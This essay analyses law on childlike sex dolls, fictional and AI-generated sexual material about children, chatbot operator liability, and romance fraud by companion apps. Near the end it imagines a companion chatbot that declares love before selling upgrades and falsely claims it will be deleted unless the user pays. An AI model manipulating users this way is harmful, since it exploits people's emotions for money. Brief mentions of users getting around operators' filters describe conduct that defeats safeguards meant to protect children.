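The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested in 2014 that childlike robots might be used to treat paedophiles as methadone is used to treat heroin addicts. If he is right, a ban could leave some children less safe. Michael Seto, a leading researcher on paedophilia whom Chatterjee quotes, thinks that a doll might be a safer outlet for some paedophiles and might aggravate the frustration of others. That would make the effects of dolls harder to study, because the two effects could cancel out in an average and researchers could wrongly conclude that dolls make no difference.

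Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, asks whether governments should let scientists test Arkin's idea. He treats dolls as very simple robots, so his argument covers both. A trial would cost time and money that could go to other ways of protecting children, he argues, and is worth running only if there is a plausible mechanism and a realistic prospect of learning the answer. He has four doubts:

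1. **Current treatment works differently.** Clinicians teach patients to control their desires, sometimes with drugs that suppress them. The German Dunkelfeld project has treated people this way since 2005 and reports good results against comparison groups, though it did not assign patients at random.
2. **Venting tends to fail.** People often believe that anger fades once they let it out. In one well-known experiment, people who hit a punching bag while thinking of someone who had angered them became more likely to punish that person afterwards.
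3. **Research in psychology and medicine is often unreliable.** Many studies are small, journals prefer positive results, and other teams often fail to repeat the findings.
4. **The people concerned are hidden.** Most never see a therapist, much abuse goes unreported, and a randomised trial would raise serious ethical problems.

Danaher considers the last two doubts more decisive. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argue that access to substitutes probably reduces abuse. They cite paedophiles' own reports that pornography relieves their urges, and statistics from countries where pornography became easier to get without a rise in sex crimes against children. Danaher replies that crime in general fell in many countries over the same period and that other studies connect such material with abuse.

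His doubts about venting are weaker than they look. A punching-bag experiment is weak evidence about dolls, because anger at one person passes while a sexual preference usually lasts for life. His doubts that research can show whether dolls prevent abuse are stronger, but they apply equally to any study that claimed to show dolls lead to abuse.

Danaher's deciding reason for restriction is legal moralism. He thinks that sexual enjoyment of a childlike robot shows a bad character in most users, and that this justifies restriction unless someone can show a large benefit. Restriction need not mean prison, he adds, and could mean heavy fines. A reader who shares Mill's view instead can appeal only to caution, which does not clearly favour a ban when either banning or allowing the robots might endanger children.

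Danaher concludes that restriction is the wisest choice but calls the case for a careful trial reasonable. He says anyone running a trial should refuse money from companies with a stake in the outcome, register each test in advance and publish every result. They should also license and track every device, and plan how to end the trial and keep the devices from spreading. These safeguards would not solve the problem of hidden offenders.

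### Chatterjee's narrower offences

Bela Chatterjee, a law lecturer at Lancaster, pointed to gaps in English law. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs, and a 2009 offence covers other images of children, but neither covers dolls. As a result, it can be illegal to own a picture but legal to own a three-dimensional model of the same thing. She proposed new offences concerning a "simulated child", a term broad enough to avoid arguments over when a doll becomes a robot.

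Under her proposal, it would be a crime to make, distribute or possess a doll modelled on a real child, with sentences matching those for indecent photographs. She argues that a sexual copy violates the child's dignity even if the child never learns about it. A defendant could avoid conviction for this offence by proving that the doll depicted an entirely fictional child.

Chatterjee found bans on invented dolls harder to justify. She relied on cultural harm, the idea that openly circulating such dolls helps make the sexual abuse of children seem normal. This supports punishing people who distribute the dolls, or who make or keep them for distribution, but with lower sentences. It does not support punishing someone who makes a doll at home and never shows it to anyone, because a secret doll cannot influence public attitudes.

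Chatterjee's approach matches the rule to its reasons more carefully than most legislatures have, but it fits the market badly because most owners buy their dolls. Someone who orders an invented doll from abroad and keeps it hidden doesn't influence public attitudes by using it, but the purchase funds the trade that Chatterjee wants to stop. The British bill avoids this problem by covering every owner, which means it also covers the private conduct she wanted to leave alone.

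### A childlike chatbot without a body

None of the doll statutes would cover a bodiless chatbot that plays a child in a sexual conversation. The Australian offence requires a doll or other object that resembles a person, and a phone running an app does not. German law requires a physical replica. The Texas bill includes robots, but only anatomically correct ones. Even Chatterjee's simulated child is an "object". All of these definitions could cover a childlike doll with a chatbot inside it, because the body alone is enough. Naomi Miles, who runs the British campaign group CEASE, welcomed the new doll bill and then asked for equal urgency about "digital equivalents".

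England's Obscene Publications Act 1959 could cover more than the new bill. The Act applies to written text, and publishing to one person is enough, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *R v GS* (2012), a case about paedophilic fantasies in an online chat. An operator whose chatbot sent similar text to a user might therefore be publishing obscene material. However, Parliament wrote the Act for human publishers, and a court would have to decide who had published a reply that no person wrote or read before it was sent.

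The reasons for banning dolls apply to chatbots to different degrees. Brown and Shelling's argument about escalation relies on people's preference for physical things, which would make a chatbot less dangerous than a doll. Their argument about desensitisation suggests the opposite. They worry that a silent doll never shows its user the distress that a real child would feel, and that a robot might give only positive responses. A chatbot in the role of a willing child would also give only positive responses, and would do so in words and at length.

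A legislature that wanted to extend the ban to chatbots would also need a new way to decide whether a character is a child. Jurors can look at a doll, but a chatbot character may have no picture, or may claim to be 18 while talking about primary school. The law would have to go by what the character says and how the user addresses it. That evidence is easier to collect than evidence of how someone used a doll, since the operator may have stored the whole conversation.

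## Is sexual material about children who do not exist a crime?

Doll laws do not cover a chatbot without a body, but older laws cover the text it produces and any pictures. In the United States, whether the material is illegal depends on whether it is obscene, whether it is a picture, and whether the accused did more than keep it at home. Canada and Australia put much invented material, including writing, in the same legal category as pictures of real abuse.

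### Four Supreme Court rulings

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The court accepted that obscenity generally has no free-speech protection, but said the state has no business telling a man what he may read or watch alone at home. Georgia had argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of the films, a reason Feinberg would have called hard paternalism, and the court rejected it. Later rulings limited the right to possession at home, so people have no right to buy obscene material, import it even for private use, or send it across state lines.

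*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned two films of real boys that a man had sold to an undercover police officer. New York banned the sale of such films whether or not they were obscene. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of a recent appeals court opinion, lists five reasons why the Supreme Court upheld the ban:

- Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an exceptionally important aim.
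- A film is a permanent record of the abuse, and its circulation adds to the harm.
- Sales give producers a financial motive.
- The films have little or no value.
- Treating them as unprotected is consistent with the court's earlier decisions on speech.

The first three reasons concern the child who is photographed or filmed, which is why prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity when the child is real.

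The defendant in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) had four sexual photographs of adolescents at home and relied on *Stanley*. The Supreme Court rejected his argument because Ohio was trying to protect the children in such pictures rather than control his thoughts. The state banned possession to attack the market at every level. The court added that abusers use the pictures to seduce other children.

None of these rulings settled whether such material is illegal when no real child is involved. In 1996 Congress extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones, and did not require the image to be obscene. An adult-entertainment trade association challenged the law, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck down this part. The Court reasoned that *Ferber* was about how a picture is made, and that making a virtual picture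 doesn't involve abusing a child. It also objected that the ban threatened serious work, and mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*, in which one of the lovers is 13.

The government had offered four other reasons. It said that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and the court answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might get hold of it. The government also said that the images whet the appetites of paedophiles, but the court found no more than a "remote connection" between the images and any later abuse. The government's third argument was that virtual images sustain the market for real ones. The court called this implausible, reasoning that if the two were interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing a child. Finally, the government said that realistic fakes make it hard to prove that a real picture is real. The court replied that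 the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

### Congress turns to obscenity

Congress responded in 2003 with a new offence, section 1466A of title 18 of the US Code. It covers any obscene "visual depiction of any kind", including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture or painting, that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor need not exist. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries the same penalties as distributing or receiving pictures of real children, and a separate subsection punishes simple possession.

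A second version of the offence requires only that an image of certain sexual acts lack serious value, which is one of the three parts of the *Miller* test. A federal judge in Iowa held this version unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about a collector of Japanese comics, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it in *United States v. Dean* (2011).

Congress avoided the 2002 ruling by relying on obscenity, but this changed the reason for the ban from protecting a child, as in *Ferber*, to a picture's offense against community standards, as in *Miller*. The new reason is much closer to Devlin's view that a society may defend its morality by law.

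Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote a Senate report on the 2003 law. The senators expected realistic virtual images to stay "prohibitively expensive" to make for the foreseeable future, so nearly all such pictures would still show real children. Image generators have made that prediction obsolete. The senators also called the pictures "a byproduct of, and not the primary reason for," the abuse of children. If that is right, it weakens both sides of the market argument. Banning fakes would not stop people who abuse children for other reasons and film it, and neither would the availability of cheap fakes, contrary to what the Supreme Court suggested.

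Hall and Carpenter represent Eddie Seaton, an Arkansas man whose case tested how section 1466A applies to drawings. Officers found three sexual anime images of boys with an adult woman on his computer, and about 300 images of real abuse among the computer's deleted files. A jury convicted him of receiving the drawings and possessing the real images, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in total.

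In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a three-judge Eighth Circuit panel upheld both convictions in a short unpublished opinion. The panel held that obscene images have no First Amendment protection whether the children in them are real or fictional, and that a reasonable jury could find these drawings obscene.

Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on 5 March 2026. They argue that the statute defines a minor as a "person" and that a cartoon is not one. On their reading, the clause saying that the minor need not exist only relieves prosecutors of having to identify a real victim. That reading is strained, because the law names cartoons and sculptures. They argue more convincingly that nobody can say how old a drawn character is unless the artist does, particularly if the character is partly an alien. They also argue that almost any jury will find a sexual picture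 of a child offensive, so the obscenity requirement may protect very little of what the Supreme Court protected in 2002.

The petition does not rely on *Stanley*, which would have helped little because the jury convicted Seaton of receiving the drawings, not of keeping them. On 27 March, Solicitor General Sauer waived the government's right to respond unless the Supreme Court requested a response (*Waiver*, 2026). Five months later, another appeals court was still asking the Supreme Court for guidance.

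### *United States v. Anderegg*

That request came from the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, on 25 August 2026. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) set out the government's account. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI, and searched his home. They say he had installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added other software to extend it, and made hundreds of realistic images. The government concedes that none of the images in the charges shows a real child.

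Prosecutors brought four charges:

1. producing obscene images of minors
2. distributing them
3. transferring obscene material to a minor under 16
4. possessing at least one such image

The trial judge dismissed only the fourth charge, for possession, because *Stanley* protects keeping obscene material at home but not making it or sending it to others. The government appealed, and its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the possession charge rested solely on what Anderegg had in his home.

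The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the defendant's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet, so the case involved interstate commerce. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, but the judges found that the earlier ruling depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

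The remaining question was whether virtual images are dangerous enough to be treated like the real ones in *Osborne*. According to Law.co, the government argued that abusers use virtual images for grooming, that the images make sex with children seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that investigators increasingly cannot tell the two apart and waste time searching for children who do not exist. The judges held that the Supreme Court had rejected all four reasons in 2002. They had misgivings about applying a ruling that old to present technology, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

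This reasoning is weakest on the last argument. When the Supreme Court said in 2002 that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech, it was discussing images that might not be obscene. Anderegg's images are allegedly obscene, and if they are, the First Amendment protects them only inside his home. The government pointed out this difference, and the Seventh Circuit answered mainly that the government's reasons were the same as before.

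The result also depended on evidence. The 2002 ruling left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. According to the Seventh Circuit, the government only restated arguments from its brief in the 2002 case. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive, as the Australian review of childlike dolls had. A government with better evidence might therefore win a later case without any change in the law.

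Lee also wrote a concurrence, which one of the other two judges joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance when a suitable case arises. He noted that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice Thomas wrote then that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that pictures showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in banning some lawful pictures. Lee cited experts who think such proof may already be impossible. He also cited reports that large numbers of AI-generated images are taking up investigators' time.

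Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset for training image generators. He suggested that if such generators need real images to learn from, demand for their output could create demand for real abuse, which was the concern in *Osborne*. The finding does not show that anyone abused a child to supply the images. Lee acknowledged that the record was insufficient to settle these questions.

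The ruling protects less than it first appears to. Stanley was convicted of possessing finished films, whereas someone who keeps AI-generated images has often made them too. The production charge against Anderegg concerns the same laptop. It survived the trial judge's ruling and was not part of the government's appeal to the Seventh Circuit. If making obscene images at home remains a crime, prosecutors can often charge people with production instead of possession. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Calvert (2026) called on the Supreme Court in November to clarify the law in light of generative AI.

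### Canada, England and Australia

Canada's Supreme Court accepted much of the reasoning that the US Supreme Court rejected a year later. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), a Vancouver man challenged the ban on possessing child pornography after police seized photographs and his own stories. The Canadian definition covered drawings, imaginary people and writing that encouraged sexual crimes against children. The judges held that Parliament needed only a reasoned fear of harm, not scientific proof that such material causes abuse. They thought it reasonable to fear that the material might distort its owners' attitudes, feed their fantasies and help them groom children.

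The Canadian judges still made two exceptions, because they thought a complete ban came too close to punishing thought. People may keep writing or pictures that they created alone and hold only for their own use, and privately held recordings of their own lawful sexual activity. At Sharpe's second trial, in 2002, the judge acquitted him over the stories, partly because they had artistic merit, and convicted him over photographs. In 2005, Parliament widened the definition to include writing that mainly describes sexual activity with a minor for a sexual purpose, even if it does not encourage anyone to act.

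English law treats images differently depending on whether they look like photographs. Those that do fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978, even if software made them. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and other images that do not, and possessing one is punishable by up to three years in prison. To be illegal under the 2009 Act, an image must be pornographic, must focus on a child's genitals or show one of several listed acts, and must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. The child can be imaginary. Unlike *Stanley*, the Act makes no exception for possession at home.

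Recent British proposals have moved from images to the systems that make them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. This offence can be enforced without tracing every picture, but it may not cover a general-purpose model that someone has misused, because the model was not designed to produce such images. In February 2026 the government announced that it would also extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to chatbots the Act did not cover. Those duties depend on what is already illegal, so they do not by themselves make a fictional conversation a crime.

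Australia goes furthest. Its federal Criminal Code defines child abuse material to include material that depicts or describes a person who is, or appears to be, under 18 engaging in sexual activity, if reasonable people would find the material offensive. Using the internet to obtain or send it is punishable by up to 15 years in prison. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge ruled that a cartoon character could be a "person" under such laws and upheld a conviction over sexual parodies of *The Simpsons*. He reasoned that cartoons could fuel demand for material that involves real abuse, an argument the US Supreme Court had called implausible.

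| Country | Invented images | Written text | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A crime if obscene | A crime to send, receive or sell if obscene | Protected, at least if no real child appears |
| Canada | A crime | A crime if it encourages abuse or mainly describes it for a sexual purpose | A crime, except for private work by one person |
| England and Wales | A crime if realistic and indecent, or if it meets the 2009 test | A crime to publish if obscene | A crime for images, but usually not for text |
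| Australia | A crime | A crime if offensive | A crime |

### Written stories

Section 1466A covers only visual depictions, so US prosecutors use older obscenity laws against text, the form closest to a chatbot conversation. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that a book without pictures can be obscene. No child takes part in writing a story, so *Ferber* does not apply, and prosecutors must satisfy the full *Miller* test.

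In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions of a man who had used a computer at a Virginia state employment office. The charges covered cartoons, photographs of real children, and e-mails that described the sexual abuse of children in words alone. He relied on *Stanley*, but the judges distinguished keeping material at home from moving it through the channels of commerce. Under that distinction, a person can be prosecuted for receiving a text that they could lawfully keep.

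Karen Fletcher ran a website of stories about the sexual abuse of children and charged a small number of subscribers to read them. Federal prosecutors indicted her in 2006 for distributing obscene text. She had agoraphobia and pleaded guilty in 2008 rather than face a public trial, so no jury decided whether the stories were obscene. The judge sentenced her to probation and home detention.

Thomas Arthur, a Texan, ran a larger paid website and went to trial. A jury convicted him over both stories and drawings, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The Fifth Circuit upheld all but one of the convictions in *United States v. Arthur* (2022). The Eighth Circuit later relied on this decision in Seaton's case for the rule that the child does not have to exist.

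Fletcher and Arthur were publishers, and Whorley had exchanged messages with other people, so none of them was simply writing in private. Seaton's indictment, by contrast, did not include a charge over the handwritten stories that officers found near his computer. He admitted writing them many years earlier.

Canada and Australia include text in their main definitions of child sexual abuse material, so they do not have to rely on obscenity law to cover it. English law punishes publishing obscene text under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, and a separate offence created in 2015 covers possessing a manual that gives advice on sexually abusing children. A fictional conversation would not normally count as a manual, but it could if it gave usable advice.

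### Who is liable when a chatbot plays a child?

Suppose an adult asks a commercial companion chatbot to play a child in a sexual scene, and it does so in text. In the United States, the operator looks most like Fletcher or Arthur, because it sends sexual text over the internet for money. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post, does not block federal criminal charges. But prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew the nature of the material. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, sellers would stock only books they had read.

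An operator that advertises childlike characters for sexual chat would find it hard to deny that knowledge. An operator that prohibits such scenes and tries to filter them out has a much better defence if a user gets around the filters. An operator that receives repeated reports of such conversations and does nothing falls between these two. A court would also have to decide what the "work as a whole" is when the scene takes up ten minutes of a months-long friendship.

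The user could be liable for receiving obscene text, as Whorley was, even though *Stanley* would protect keeping a copy on a computer at home. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has the strongest protection, because they receive nothing from anyone during the conversation and section 1466A's ban on production does not cover text. If the chatbot also makes a picture, the user may have produced an obscene image, as Anderegg allegedly did, and an operator that knowingly sends it may have distributed one.

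In Canada, a user who saves the conversation could be liable for possession. The exception from *Sharpe* may not apply, because it protects work that a person created alone and keeps private. A user could argue that the chatbot is a writing tool like a word processor, but the software supplies half of the dialogue and the operator usually stores all of it. In Australia, the definition covers text, and a user who asks for the scene is seeking to have it sent over the internet. An operator in either country could also be liable, but the prosecution would still have to address what the company knew.

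The position in England is nearly the reverse. The operator might be publishing obscene text to the user, but the user's messages reach only a machine, and obscenity law concerns text that might corrupt people. A prosecutor could argue that employees who review conversations also read the messages. That would be an odd basis for convicting the user, because the company would have supplied both the chatbot and the only human readers.

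An operator faces greater legal risk if the user is a child. The third charge against Anderegg, transferring obscene material to a minor under 16, does not depend on whether the child in the material exists, and the offence covers text as well as images. Prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the recipient's age. An operator can use age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, to keep children out of sexual conversations. But if it detects that a user is 14 and lets the conversation continue, prosecutors can use the result as evidence that it knew the user's age.

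## When does pretended love count as fraud?

Obscenity law does not cover most companion chatbot messages, because they are affectionate rather than obscene. But a chatbot that declares its love and then offers a paid upgrade does roughly what a romance scammer does, and romance scams are a crime. Whether the chatbot's operator is also committing fraud depends on what makes those scams criminal.

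### The elements of fraud

Lawyers usually divide fraud into five elements. A victim who sues for damages has to prove all of them, but a prosecutor does not.

| Element | Civil claim for deceit | US wire fraud | UK Fraud Act 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Required | Required, and it must be material (important enough to influence a decision) | Required, but a misleading statement is enough |
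| Knowledge | The speaker knew it was false or did not care | The speaker knew | The speaker knew it was, or might be, untrue or misleading |
| Intent | To make the victim act on it | To obtain money or property by deception | To gain money or property dishonestly, or to expose someone else to losing it |
| Reliance by the victim | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Loss | Required | Not required | Not required |

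Wire fraud also requires an electronic communication, such as an internet message. It carries up to 20 years in prison, while the Fraud Act offence carries up to 10.

The US Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that a federal fraud conviction does not require the victim to suffer a financial loss. A painting contractor had won public contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along. The painting was satisfactory and the state lost nothing, yet the justices unanimously upheld the convictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), the injury lies in parting with money because of a lie, even if the buyer gets good value.

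Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that this would make a babysitter a federal criminal if she lied about her criminal record to get hired and then took excellent care of the children. The majority relied on materiality to exclude everyday lies but left the exact test open, and the choice of test matters a good deal for chatbots. Under one version, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the liar knew or should have known that the recipient would. Under a narrower version, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain.

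### An ordinary romance scam

Suppose a man on a dating site claims to be an army surgeon, sends a woman loving messages every day for two months, and then asks for $4,000 to fly home and meet her. He is not a surgeon and there is no flight. Because he knowingly tells important lies to get her money, he commits wire fraud in the United States and fraud by false representation in England, even if she never pays.

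In a romance fraud case, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove anything about the defendant's feelings. If he lied to get money from the victim, the request was fraudulent even if he had fallen in love with her. A man who feigns love for months because he wants company or sex does not commit fraud, because neither is money or property. Other criminal laws rarely cover this kind of deception. In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a man's lie about having had a vasectomy did not make him guilty of rape.

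A false declaration of love can be the lie in a fraud. The Fraud Act expressly covers statements about a person's state of mind. English judges took the same view in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), where company directors had misled investors about what they intended to do with borrowed money. Lord Justice Bowen said that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, although it is much harder to prove. A suitor who says "I love you" only to obtain a loan could therefore be guilty on that statement alone. In practice, prosecutors have other lies that are easier to prove, such as a false name or an invented emergency.

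Americans reported more than 70,000 romance scams in 2025 and lost $1.47 billion, according to figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, cited in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams* (Shiel, 2026). The FTC (2026) reports that losses rose 22% and gives a figure of $2,020 per person. This is presumably a median, since dividing the total by the number of reports gives about $21,000, so a minority of victims must have lost very large sums. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded a lower total of $929 million for the same year, based on its own complaints.

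In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counted 6,335 romance scam cases and £39.2 million in losses in 2025, both the highest the banking trade body has recorded. Victims made 9.7 payments on average, more than in any other type of scam it tracks, because the criminals build trust and usually start with small requests. UK Finance counts only bank transfers, which may explain why Wrotham Parish Council's public warning *Stay alert* (2026) gives a higher total of £102 million.

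### When people could sue over a broken heart

Courts once compensated people for love affairs that went wrong. Americans called these lawsuits "heart balm" because the money was supposed to soothe the plaintiff. Someone whose fiancé broke off an engagement could sue for breach of promise and recover damages for humiliation and lost prospects. These plaintiffs were almost always women. A suit for seduction originally let a father sue the man who had slept with his daughter, on the theory that the father had lost her household services. Alienation of affections let a husband or wife sue the outsider who had broken up the marriage.

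A man who proposed in good faith and then changed his mind was as liable for breach of promise as one who had never intended to marry, so none of these suits was strictly about deception.

Indiana abolished the suits in 1935 through a bill by the legislator Roberta West Nicholson. New York followed that year, and most other states eventually abolished at least some of them. Reformers said that unscrupulous women blackmailed rich men, who would pay to keep their letters out of the newspapers. They also thought it degrading to put a price on affection, and outdated to treat a daughter's chastity as her father's asset. The evidence of widespread blackmail was mostly anecdotes and sensational press reports. England abolished breach of promise in 1970. A few states, including North Carolina, still allow suits for alienation of affections.

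The new statutes also blocked some claims about deception. In *Askew v. Askew* (1994), a Californian sued his former wife for fraud. Before they married, she had told him that she was sexually attracted to him. He had put property in their joint names, and she later admitted that she had never been attracted to him. A jury sided with him, but the California Court of Appeal reversed the verdict under the state's heart-balm statute. The court called the idea of a jury deciding whether romantic declarations were true "almost ridiculously wooden".

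Jill Hasday, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Intimate Lies and the Law* (2019) that judges now protect intimate deceivers too much. In her account, courts often deny a deceived lover or spouse a remedy they would readily give if a stranger had told the same lie. Judges treat deceit as a normal part of courtship, expect the victim to have seen through it, and say they don't want to pry into private relationships. Hasday proposes that courts presume a deceived partner has the same remedies as someone deceived in a comparable way outside a relationship, unless the deceiver shows why a particular case should be different.

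Her proposal works best for lies that have a counterpart outside intimate relationships. Hiding debts from a fiancée to get her savings is not very different from hiding them from a business partner. The proposal helps less in a case like *Askew*, because strangers do not normally transfer property to someone who says they desire them, and a couple's feelings may change several times before anyone sues. But the judges' concern for privacy looks weak when the deceiver is a company that sells affection to thousands of people.

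### Companies that supplied the false affection

In the 1980s, before companion chatbots existed, Donald Lowry ran a mail-order business in Illinois that sent lonely men letters from invented women and asked for donations. A federal jury convicted him of mail fraud in 1988, although some of his customers defended him and said the letters had comforted them. Their gratitude was not a defence because the charge was based on the pretence that the women were real.

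The Eleventh Circuit was more lenient in *United States v. Takhalov* (2016). Nightclub owners in Miami Beach had hired women to pose as tourists and bring men to the clubs, where the men bought expensive drinks without knowing that the women worked there. The appeals court threw out the wire-fraud convictions because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that this lie alone was not wire fraud if the men got the drinks they had paid for. *Kousisis* has since rejected the view that fraud requires economic loss, but a court that adopted the narrower test of materiality could still decide that the men had bargained for drinks and not for sincere company.

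The FTC has an easier task than a prosecutor because it can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent to deceive. In 2014 it brought its first case against an online dating service, run by the English company JDI Dating. New users of JDI's sites almost immediately received messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby, and they had to buy a membership to reply. The company had made up the senders' profiles, which it called "Virtual Cupids". JDI marked these profiles with a small "VC" symbol, but the FTC argued that people were unlikely to notice or understand it. The company agreed to pay $616,165 and to stop misrepresenting who was contacting its users.

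Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used fake female profiles run by bots to persuade men to buy credits for messages. In 2016 its owner settled with the FTC and a group of states for $1.6 million, in a case that also covered the theft of millions of users' data. The site's terms had at one time mentioned profiles created for users' entertainment. Few people read this notice, as with JDI's symbol, and the FTC still alleged deception.

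The FTC's 2019 case against Match produced a weaker precedent. According to the FTC, the dating site told non-paying users that someone was interested in them even when its own systems had flagged the sender as a likely scammer. The agency counted almost 500,000 subscriptions bought within a day of such a notice. A federal judge dismissed those claims in 2022 under Section 230 because the scammers, not Match, had written the messages. Match settled the remaining claims, which concerned a subscription guarantee, billing disputes and cancellation, for $14 million in August 2025. A chatbot operator would have more trouble using the Section 230 defence, since its own system writes the declarations of love.

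In July 2024, subscribers to OnlyFans, where people pay creators for sexual content and personal messages, filed a proposed class action in California. They alleged that agencies employed "chatters" to write messages in the creators' names, while subscribers believed they were talking to the creators themselves. No trial had tested this theory by the end of 2025. It looks stronger than a claim by the Miami clubs' customers, because subscribers were arguably paying for the personal attention of a particular woman. It would not help much against a companion app that tells users from the start that no human is writing.

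In all these cases, the alleged lie was that a particular person, or at least some real person, was interested in the customer. No court had to decide whether affection was sincere.

### Duties on dating sites and banks

Scammers are hard to catch, especially when they work abroad, so governments have placed duties on the businesses between them and their victims. The US House of Representatives passed the Romance Scam Prevention Act in June 2025. Shiel reports that the Senate approved it unanimously in late September 2026 and President Trump signed it on 20 October.

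The House text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), requires a dating service to warn every member who has received a message from someone it has banned over a risk of fraud. The warning must give the banned user's profile name and advise members not to send each other money. The service must normally send it within 24 hours, but may take up to three days if it judges that circumstances require, and longer if the police ask. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the duty. The House version takes effect a year after enactment, which would be October 2027.

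The warning comes after a ban because scammers often move a conversation to another app, so a victim may never learn that the dating site has deleted the profile. But the duty to warn starts only when the service decides to ban someone, and Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026) reports that a congressional investigation found Tinder's detection systems had struggled for years to keep fraudulent accounts out. The law also covers only services that introduce members to one another, whereas The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025* reports that nearly 60% of people who lost money to romance scams that year first met the scammer on social media. Companion apps also fall outside the law because they do not introduce their users to anyone.

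Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money from one UK account to another, up to £85,000 if they claim within 13 months. Over the scheme's first 18 months, firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. These figures cover all such scams. For romance scams alone, UK Finance reports that 67% of the money was returned in 2025, using a broader count that includes payments abroad.

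This rule protects victims far more than the judges Hasday criticises do, since a bank cannot refuse to pay merely because the customer should have been more suspicious. The regulator says it has seen no sign that the rule has made people significantly less cautious.

But reimbursement would rarely help the user of a companion app. It applies when the recipient is not who they claim to be or does not use the money for the agreed purpose. A user who knowingly pays a named company for a subscription meets neither condition, and a disappointed customer generally has only a civil dispute with the seller.

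### "I love you", followed by a paid upgrade

Suppose a companion app displays a notice above every chat saying that the character is software. After three weeks the character tells a user "I love you", and two messages later it suggests a $20 monthly upgrade so it can send him voice messages. He pays for the upgrade and receives the voice messages.

A chatbot's declaration of love may not count as a statement of fact. An actor who says the same words on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows he is performing, and the operator can make a similar argument based on the notice above the chat. The company's own advertising could undermine that argument. Replika, for example, has promoted itself as "the AI companion who cares". A company might defend that slogan as harmless exaggeration, but it can't defend it as the words of a fictional character.

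If the words do assert something, a prosecutor has to prove them untrue. It is very doubtful that a present-day chatbot loves anyone, but there is no agreed test for feelings in a machine. A smaller difficulty is that the Fraud Act covers statements about the state of mind of a "person", which a chatbot is not, so a prosecutor would probably have to rely on the Act's general reference to statements of fact. Parliament also provided for people who lie to machines, for example by entering someone else's card number, but not for the reverse.

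The knowledge and intent must be the operator's or its staff's. If the model produced the declaration unprompted and the sales message appeared on a fixed schedule, nobody may have intended the combination. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if engineers had instructed the character to declare its love just before each offer, or had tested several versions and kept the one that sold the most upgrades. Under the Fraud Act, it would be enough that they knew the declaration might be misleading and dishonestly used it to make money.

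The two tests for materiality left open in *Kousisis* lead to different results here. Software's claim to love him might not lead a reasonable person who has read the notice to spend money. But the broader test also covers a speaker who knows that this recipient will take the words seriously, and a company can see from its own records which users do. Under the narrower test the company has a good defense, much like Gorsuch's babysitter, because the user paid for voice messages and got them.

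The voice messages would also make a civil claim difficult, because the user would have to show that he relied on the declaration and received less than his money's worth. A criminal prosecution would probably fail in both countries on these facts, mainly because of the notice and because the company delivered what it sold.

That result could change if the character instead wrote, falsely, that the company would delete it tonight unless he upgraded. This is an ordinary false statement about what a business will do, and knowing that he is talking to software gives him no reason to disbelieve it. The same goes for a false promise that no employee can read the conversation. Disclosing that a companion is a machine does not entitle the operator to deceive users about other things.

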